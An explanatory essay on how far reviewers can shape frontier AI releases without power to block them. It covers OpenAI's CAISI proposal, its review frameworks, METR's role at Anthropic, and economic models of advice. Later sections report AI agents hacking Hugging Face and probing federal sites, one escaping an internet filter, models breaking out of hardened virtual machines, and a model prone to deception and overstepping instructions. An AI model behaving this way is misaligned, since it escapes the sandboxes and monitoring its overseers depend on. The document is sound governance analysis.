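# Oversight that can shape the release of frontier AI but cannot stop it

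## What does it mean to review a release without being able to stop it?

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed that a US government body test the most capable AI models before their public release and recommend ways to make them safer. Under the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that body would have no authority "to approve or block deployments". Each model's developer would decide whether to release it.

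The body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. The models are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Many other bodies, including committees inside AI companies, nonprofit testing groups and government institutes, are in the position CAISI would be in. They examine frontier models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a tendency to act against the developer's intentions, but someone else decides on release. Release means making a model available to people outside the company, which the industry also calls deployment. A reviewer is any person or body that examines a model or a release plan but does not make the release decision. A review is advisory if whoever makes that decision may accept or reject the findings.

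### From training to release

A developer first trains a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces useful output. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model that people can test.

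Internal use usually comes next: staff run the model inside the company, for instance to write code or do research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it, and a company may never release a model at all. A developer that wants outside users can start with limited access, for chosen customers or testers. General access opens the model to anyone through an app or a programming interface, while the model keeps running on servers under the developer's control. With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters for download and can no longer control or recall the copies. This last difference matters a lot to a reviewer, because after release the developer can still switch off a hosted model or add safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk, such as monitoring or training the model to refuse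 dangerous requests, but can do neither to downloaded copies.

Review can happen at any of these points. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to outside users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees get a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs further tests and examines alerts from internal use, and outside parties test the most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for some review even earlier, with structured safety documentation required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

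Outside testers mostly take part in the pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. If they receive only an early checkpoint, they test a different version of the model from the one released. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI developers, that it gave outside testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

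Legal duties are weakest while a model is used only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes rules that apply mainly once a developer releases a model externally, with little mandatory disclosure before then. Yet models do fail during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited staff use of a model trained for long tasks, which exposed kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI says it paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. A reviewer relying only on the earlier tests would have missed them too, and a reviewer who arrives just before release is too late to prevent any harm the model does during internal use.

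### What a reviewer may be able to do

Reviewers hold very different powers. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. To see. The reviewer gets information and nothing else. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point to the private periodic reports that developers must write under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
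2. To publish. The reviewer can tell the public what it found. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of its own employees. METR will publish its risk assessments, and under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) the company can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto publication.
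3. To recommend. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and advises on whether a model is safe enough to release. Leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations" under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results.
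4. To impose binding conditions, terms on a release that will otherwise go ahead. The Safety and Security Committee on OpenAI's board can require measures to reduce risk, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring.
5. To delay. The chair of that committee, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models".
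6. To refuse, that is, to stop a release before it happens. This is a veto. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on US aviation regulation, in which the government could block a release that fails. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, contrasts the two proposals.
7. To withdraw, which means having a model restricted or taken off the market after release. Anthropic's proposal includes this power as well, since the government could also reverse a release.

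This order is rough. Withdrawal ranks last because it removes a product that people already rely on, but it comes after the danger has begun and achieves very little when a model's weights are open. A reviewer with a stronger power may also lack the weaker ones. For example, an agency might be able to order a model off the market without having had the right to test it beforehand.

A reviewer's influence also depends on timing. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed, based on the evidence in that report alone, with the conclusion that models automating research and development posed a very low risk of catastrophe. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and it recommended better staff surveys on how Anthropic uses its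 models. Readers can learn a good deal from the review about how strong Anthropic's original case was. But people outside the company were already using Opus 4.6, so the criticism could improve later reports but could not change the terms on which that model was released.

### Three tests for any arrangement

The name of an arrangement can be a poor guide to the power behind it. "Mandatory evaluation", for example, sounds like a gate. Three questions do better:

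- Who makes the release decision?
- What happens if the reviewer objects?
- What happens if the reviewer has said nothing by the deadline?

OpenAI's proposal for CAISI would require developers to submit to an evaluation but let them decide whether to release the model. If CAISI objects, the developer must publish the findings and its response to them, and may then release the model anyway. If CAISI cannot finish in time because it lacks staff or hardware, the developer may release "without penalty". Khan concludes that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission "is not really a gate", and compares the arrangement to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule attached.

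OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence of a developer's restraint, but not of any outsider's power to refuse a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done badly on tests of alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision but objected that OpenAI had made it, since a company with a financial interest in a launch could as easily have decided the other way, and its competitors still might. One reader replied in the comments that only a model's creator can decide not to release it.

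People tend to overlook the third question, about the default on silence, although it can reverse the answer to the second. Combining the two gives four basic arrangements:

| Arrangement | If the reviewer objects | If the reviewer is silent at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory review with a time limit | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead |
| Advisory review that must finish first | Release may go ahead | Release waits |
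| Veto, with silence as consent | Release stops | Release may go ahead |
| Permit | Release stops | Release waits |

In the second row, the reviewer has no veto but can delay a release indefinitely by never finishing its review. A law that made CAISI's evaluation compulsory without a time limit would have this effect, perhaps unintentionally. In the third row, the reviewer has a full veto but loses it for any model it doesn't review in time. A surge in releases or a budget cut would then weaken the veto without any change in the law. Khan similarly objects that the time limit in OpenAI's plan removes the last obstacle to release just when CAISI is overloaded. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

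### Power on paper and power in effect

These tests classify the rules, which can differ greatly from practice. If OpenAI's leadership accepted every recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group, the group would in effect be a gatekeeper, whatever the framework allows leadership to do. Similarly, a regulator that has a statutory veto but never uses it may in effect be only an adviser.

Kolter's committee is somewhere in between. It has the authority to halt a release, but Kolter, its chair, spoke of having "requested" delays, as an adviser would. Not For Private Gain nonetheless counts the two requests as an exercise of the committee's authority to delay. Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review. A request for information can also delay a launch if the review has to wait for the answer.

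The number of refusals is a misleading measure of effective power. A regulator may have no refusals on record because developers expect it to refuse weak models, and so repair or abandon them before submitting them. An adviser whose advice is always followed may have learned to recommend what the decider already wanted. Cases where the reviewer and the decider wanted different things and one of them gave way are more informative. Two delays are some evidence of this kind, though they would be stronger evidence if management had opposed them.

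Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the point about revocation still applies, because a ban on vetoing reports lasts only as long as the access the reports depend on. Still, ending that access would be conspicuous, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly promised to continue it and compared the arrangement to supervisors embedded in banks. That gives METR some leverage, though much less than a bank supervisor has.

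### A reviewer who may impose any condition

If a law forbids a reviewer to refuse a release but lets it attach any condition, the reviewer's power is hard to classify. The developer decides whether to release, and if the reviewer objects, the release goes ahead on the reviewer's terms. Formally, the reviewer can only impose binding conditions.

But a reviewer who wants to stop the model only has to set a condition that the developer cannot meet. The reviewer could demand a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as rigorous as those for nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them that rigorous for AI. Or the reviewer could demand proof that the risk of losing control of the model is below some figure, although Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure that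 risk. A condition that the developer could meet can also stop a release if meeting it would cost more than the release would earn, or take so long that competitors would overtake the model. Restricting access to employees is also a condition, and it amounts to refusing the release. Not For Private Gain treats setting conditions and stopping a release as parts of one scale, describing the measures that OpenAI's board committee can require as running "up to and including halting model releases".

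The same holds in reverse. A reviewer with a veto can obtain almost any condition by threatening to use it.

The power to set conditions therefore differs from the power to refuse only if there are limits on the conditions. The law might require that conditions be achievable with existing methods, that they address a risk the reviewer has identified, or that the burden they impose be proportionate to that risk. Someone other than the reviewer also has to settle disputes about those limits, because a reviewer that judges its own conditions can call any of them reasonable. Even then, the effect of a condition depends on how the developer planned to release the model. A requirement to keep the model on the developer's own servers is mild for a company that sells access through an app, but it amounts to a veto for one that planned to publish the weights.

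## How can a reviewer who cannot refuse still reduce risk?

A developer weighs what it expects to gain from a release against what it expects to lose. A reviewer without a veto can change the outcome by telling the developer something it did not know, or by giving it more to lose from a risky release. Both approaches have worked, though the clearest successes involved problems that were easy to fix.

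### New information and cheaper fixes

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers found two security flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker because other protections would block their use. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

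CAISI needed no authority to get the flaws fixed, because OpenAI had not known about them, the repair was quick, and the people at risk were OpenAI's own customers. A veto would have added little, except perhaps an earlier fix. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so users were already exposed.

A reviewer can also help a developer strengthen safeguards that it is already working on. From May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute attacked again after OpenAI repaired each weakness it found. The work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed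 its product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives helping developers in this way as one of the institute's two purposes, alongside informing governments.

The institute judged OpenAI's safeguards much stronger by the end, and its tests of other systems also suggest improvement. Computer Weekly reported that, over several generations of models, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works against all of a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours. The testers could still bypass every system they tested. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from outside advice, since developers were also working on their own safeguards. OpenAI was also describing advice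 that it took, and companies have little reason to publicise the recommendations they turn down, so such accounts are good evidence that advice can work but not of how often it does.

Some reviews improve the argument for a release but change the safeguards little. In 2025 Anthropic had METR and an internal team review its report on sabotage risk, the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR says that both the report and the outside review went through several revisions. Anthropic (2025) described its later edits as clarifying the situation "rather than introducing new safeguards". But METR's questions also exposed a misunderstanding inside Anthropic about its training methods, and the company changed some practices sooner as a result.

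The review METR published in May 2026 had similar effects. METR had noticed that Anthropic counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR no longer objected to the presentation of the evidence, but it kept its recommendations. Correcting a report reduces risk only if the correction later changes someone's decision.

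### Making a risky release more expensive

Khan calls the pressure that published findings would create under OpenAI's plan for CAISI "reputational and informational". Customers, investors and journalists may react badly to a company that ignored a warning.

The best measurement of such pressure comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that broke its rules. It used a cutoff to choose which cases to publicise, and Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from other causes. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

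This only partly carries over to AI. OSHA publicised breaches of law, and it can also impose penalties. Employers also seem to have improved mainly to avoid costly reactions from their workers, and the American Economic Association cautions that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect. A frontier developer's staff are hard to replace and could put similar pressure on it. But most people whom a catastrophe would hurt have no dealings with the developer, and some customers may prefer a capable model with weak safeguards. Publicity should therefore work best on risks that customers share, such as those from the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

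Johnson's result is also relevant to prevention, because the workplaces that improved were not the ones in the press release. Developers, too, may fix problems before a review starts if they expect the reviewer to find them. A company's own disclosures might prompt other developers to fix problems too. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. No rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

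A reviewer can also resign or withdraw its endorsement, as members of corporate ethics boards and drug advisory panels have done. The protest is believable because the reviewer gives up its access and influence to make it. But a reviewer can do this only once, and it hurts the developer only if the developer relied on the reviewer's reputation.

A reviewer's written warning may matter most after an accident. A common test of negligence asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If the reviewer named the precaution and estimated the risk beforehand, the warning gives the people suing much of their evidence, and the developer cannot claim it didn't know about the risk. The prospect of such a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to take the advice before any accident happens.

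The strength of that reason depends on liability law, which decides who pays for harm. Khan calls audits and disclosure the "detection layer" of OpenAI's plan and liability its "consequence layer", and argues that detection binds nobody unless consequences follow. The plan rules out blanket safe harbours, which would protect developers from responsibility altogether, but leaves open who could sue, what standard of care would apply, and whether complying with the rules would shield a developer or only count as evidence of care. If compliance were a shield, going through a review could make a risky release cheaper. Liability may also discourage a company from seeking candid advice that it might have to produce in court.

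Liability is a weak incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. Khan points out that damages paid after a loss of control or a biological attack do not undo the event. A developer also cannot pay more than it has, so once damages exceed its assets, further harm does not increase its expected loss.

### When the developer believes the advice

A developer may also doubt what a reviewer tells it, particularly if it thinks the reviewer is more cautious than the facts warrant. Economists study this problem in models of "cheap talk", in which messages take no money or effort to send and nobody can verify them. In the classic model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both.

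Suppose the sender is a reviewer who has learned how dangerous a model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The receiver is the developer, who wants the strength of its safeguards to equal the danger. The reviewer always wants them 0.1 stronger than the developer does. If the developer believed exact reports, the reviewer would add 0.1 to each. The developer would learn to subtract 0.1, the reviewer would exaggerate further, and exact figures would no longer be informative.

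A vaguer report can still be credible. The equations in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), imply that this reviewer can credibly convey at most whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The developer responds with safeguards at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A reviewer who finds a danger of exactly 0.3 would like safeguards of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the danger is lower, the reviewer prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, 0.65, so the reviewer never gains by lying. When the difference in preferences shrinks to 0.05, the reviewer can distinguish three ranges. At 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel's general result is that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences move closer together.

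AI review fits these assumptions only in part. The model assumes that the adviser knows more than the decider. A government institute may know more than a developer about biological weapons, but the developer usually knows more about its own system. The model also assumes that the adviser can't prove its claims, but CAISI had built a working attack, so OpenAI could check the finding without trusting CAISI's judgement. A developer has no such way to check an estimate of the chance that people will lose control of an AI system, so that estimate is much closer to cheap talk. A reviewer's own leanings will therefore damage its credibility most on the risks with the least hard evidence.

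The model also has only one scale, but an adviser can sometimes convey more when there are several questions. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The seller would like to sell either, so the buyer can believe what the seller says about which is better, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer may ignore a reviewer's constant demands for more safeguards but still trust the reviewer on which of two safeguards works better.

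Many release decisions are yes or no, whereas Sobel and Crawford's receiver can choose any point on a scale. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies a decider who must accept or reject a project on the advice of an expert who gains something extra from acceptance. If the expert's bias is small, the decider follows the recommendation, which gives the same result as letting the expert decide. If the bias is large and the decider would otherwise have rejected the project, the decider ignores the advice and rejects it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a cautious reviewer advising a developer that is about to launch. The developer will follow advice to hold back if it thinks the reviewer is only a little more cautious than itself, but will launch whatever the reviewer recommends if it thinks the reviewer is much more cautious.

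A government faces a different choice. It can leave the decision to the developer, or keep the decision and ask the developer for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that it is better to delegate to a better-informed party unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to one's own uncertainty. Delegating but keeping a veto is usually worse than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. A party that fears a veto has reason to adjust its proposals towards what will pass, and so reveals less of what it knows.

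That result may not justify leaving releases to developers. Dessein's model, like Crawford and Sobel's, treats errors towards caution and equal errors towards risk as equally bad, which is a poor description of a release that could end in catastrophe. The conflict of interest may also be extreme if a developer would bear only a small part of the harm. And Garfagnini and colleagues find that delegating a yes-or-no decision has no advantage over asking for advice. They also find a drawback of shared control that could apply to AI. When a project needs both parties' consent, the expert can be less careful, because its approval takes effect only if the other side approves too. A developer facing a regulator with a veto might likewise leave some of the checking to the regulator.

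### A worked example

A developer that believes a reviewer's advice may still refuse to pay for a safeguard that mostly protects other people. Suppose a release is worth 100 to the developer, and a disaster would cost society 10,000, of which the developer would bear 500. The chance of disaster is 4%. Safeguard A costs 10 and cuts that chance to 1.5%. Safeguard B costs another 30 and cuts it to 0.5%. The developer had not thought of either safeguard before the reviewer recommended both.

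Without a review, the developer expects to lose 4% of 500, which is 20, and to gain 100, so it releases the model. Society as a whole, including the developer, expects to lose 4% of 10,000, which is 400, for a net loss of 300 after counting the developer's gain of 100.

After hearing the advice, the developer adopts safeguard A, which costs 10 and saves it 12.5 by cutting the risk by 2.5 percentage points. It rejects safeguard B because cutting the risk by one more percentage point would cost 30 and save the developer only 5, although it would save society 100. If the reviewer can make both safeguards a condition of release, the developer adopts both and releases the model, because it still expects a profit.

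| Arrangement | Safeguards | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 4% | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 400 = −300 |
| Advice | A | 1.5% | 100 − 10 − 7.5 = 82.5 | 100 − 10 − 150 = −60 |
| Binding conditions | A and B | 0.5% | 100 − 40 − 2.5 = 57.5 | 100 − 40 − 50 = +10 |
| Refusal | No release | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Advice gains society 240, far more than the 70 that binding conditions add. It still leaves a release that does more harm than good.

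If B does not exist, the power to set conditions does not help. A is the only safeguard the reviewer can require, and the developer adopts it anyway, so the result stays at −60. Only refusal reaches 0, though the reviewer could try to get there by inventing an expensive condition. After paying for A, the developer has 90 of its 100 left, so a further condition costing more than 90 stops the release even if it would remove the danger completely. A condition that achieved nothing would stop the release at any cost above 82.5, because the developer also expects to pay 7.5 in damages.

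Refusing a release can also be a mistake. If B exists and the developer would install it, refusal loses society a benefit of 10.

### What the result depends on

The developer's share of the harm matters most. It adopts A only if it would bear more than 400 of the 10,000, or 4%. In the example it bears 5%, but at a share below 4% the advice would have achieved nothing. To adopt B voluntarily, it would have to bear more than 3,000. If B did not exist and the developer bore more than 6,000, it would cancel the release itself, because even with A it would expect to lose more than the remaining 90. Liability clauses in bills are meant to raise the developer's share. Publicity can create the same incentive. If rejecting B would cost the developer more than 25 in lost business, it would install B.

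The figures also assume that the reviewer's risk estimate is right. With both safeguards in place, society benefits only if the chance of disaster is below 0.6%, and the reviewer puts it at 0.5%. Nobody can yet estimate such risks to a tenth of a percentage point. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said that its staff did not understand the paths to disaster well enough to agree on a precise probability. In its February 2026 report, the company overlooked the contractor platforms where the biological filters were off. According to The Next Web, it now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low. METR reviewed the section on automated research, so it was not looking for that gap.

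An adviser's mistakes do less harm than a regulator's. If safeguard B is useless and the reviewer only recommends it, the developer declines and nobody loses anything. If the reviewer requires it, the developer spends 30 for nothing and society's result falls from −60 to −90. A 10% chance that B does nothing reduces the expected gain from a release with both safeguards to zero, and if the chance is any higher, a reviewer with a veto should refuse the release.

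The example leaves out users' gains and the effect of rivals. If users gained a further 100 from the model, releasing it with only safeguard A would be worth +40 to society, and refusing it would be a mistake. Refusal is worth 0 only if no other company releases something equally dangerous, and safeguard B costs more than 30 if it drives customers to a competitor without such a safeguard.

Developers also release models repeatedly. A developer that will want the same reviewer's good opinion next year has more reason to take its advice now, even on a safeguard like B. But the reviewer will want access to the next model, and may soften its advice to keep that access.

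## Who decides on releases inside AI companies?

Internal reviewers depend on the developer even more than outside testers do, since the executives who can ignore their advice can usually also reassign them. But they can see a model long before anyone outside the company. Developers' safety frameworks describe how these reviewers are used, and most leave the final decision to senior executives.

### How a model gets through OpenAI's review

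The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 and still used in September 2026 covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new route, for instance by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Models at either threshold need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

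The review has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. They use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it, and they choose beforehand which scores would suggest that it has reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.
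3. If the model needs new safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the residual risk.
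6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports. The board may reverse it.

The advisory group has little independence from the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and picks the chair, who has the last word within the group. The framework also calls for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the framework explicitly denies the group the ability to "filibuster". The group can therefore neither veto a release nor delay one by staying silent. Its main leverage is that employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so executives who overrule it cannot count on keeping that from their staff.

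In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than in the first framework. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI may not release the model until further safeguards have reduced it. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and the chief executive still approves releases under the older framework, to which the new document refers for details. The new document does require a written justification for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop being valid. That record could embarrass the company if one of those conditions arose and it did nothing.

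### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee became more powerful in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. One of these conditions gives the committee, which is part of the foundation's board, formal authority to halt a release.

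The committee can veto a release, but OpenAI's framework does not require the company to wait for its approval. If the committee does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. In practice, the committee's role may be closer to granting permission, since it has often asked for more information before completing its review. But it gets most of its information from the executives whose decisions it reviews.

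OpenAI's committee has less control over the rules than over individual releases. The company's legal department oversees changes to the governance framework, and the company presents material changes to the committee "for oversight", with no stated requirement that the committee approve them. Management may therefore redefine what counts as dangerous without the committee's approval, even though the committee can stop a dangerous model.

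### The first model over the Critical threshold

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

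OpenAI promised something milder. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter controls. This may have complied with the framework, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a suitable standard, and it was already tightening its security requirements. Even so, OpenAI wrote the rule, decided when it applied and set the standard for lifting the halt. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18, when Astra may already have reached that level, it was still planning the update.

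On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The evidence of danger was strong. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found and used two unknown flaws in a test meant to involve only known ones.

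The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past its refusals, and OpenAI was relying on further safeguards, including programs that detect misuse, closer monitoring of risky accounts, and a rule initially limiting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A second set of tests checked whether the model would attack surrounding computer systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

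OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it has to reach. The September announcement gave the results without those levels, so readers could not tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass or a narrow one. OpenAI also did not disclose in the announcement what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, so outsiders could not have known if the group had doubts and leadership overruled it. Later that month the company declined to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, so its executives do sometimes decide against a launch, though it is harder to establish who persuaded them.

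### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also halted training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In response, OpenAI cut off model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

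The monitoring system that OpenAI built after the attack gives employees an unusual power to pause work, including training runs. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the monitored activity. Doubt is therefore enough to stop a training run, but not a release when the advisory group is undecided. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

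Monitoring relies partly on a model's written reasoning, but research cited by Fortune (2026) shows that this reasoning does not always reveal the model's real motivations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

The second pause followed a failure on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run and later extended the pause to all training,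 testing and tool use involving its most capable models.

No regulator ordered OpenAI to pause training of its latest models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents, in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI told reporters that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

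Before resuming training, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. The pause ended on October 1. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for the research, internal use and release stages. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and a model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next.

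These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept delays for safety. They are weaker evidence that its reviews work, because each pause followed an incident that existing checks had failed to prevent. The new review before internal use could catch some problems earlier, but leadership will still have the final say if it can overrule a failed review, as it can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

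### Anthropic's policy and the promise to pause

Anthropic's executives also make the decision. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of applying the policy, decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards were good enough. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint a majority of its directors. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

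Neither body had to approve each release. The Trust's main power is to choose directors, who can replace the chief executive. Using that power could change how Anthropic behaves over several years, but it would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

The policy long contained a stronger restraint. Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to keep them safe, as Axios recalled when OpenAI slowed Astra. Version 3.0, from February 2026, weakened this commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Under it, Anthropic promised to delay development only if it both considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic has since amended the policy, reaching version 3.4 in July.

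Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company also found that its tests often could not show whether a model was over a threshold, which made a rule based on thresholds hard to apply.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The condition about leading the race is also easy to escape, because two developers that are roughly level can each say the other is ahead. Neither then has to slow down, even if both believe the risk is serious. Anthropic's reasoning about a lone pause is still plausible, but it better supports a pause that binds everyone than letting each company decide whether its own lead is large enough.

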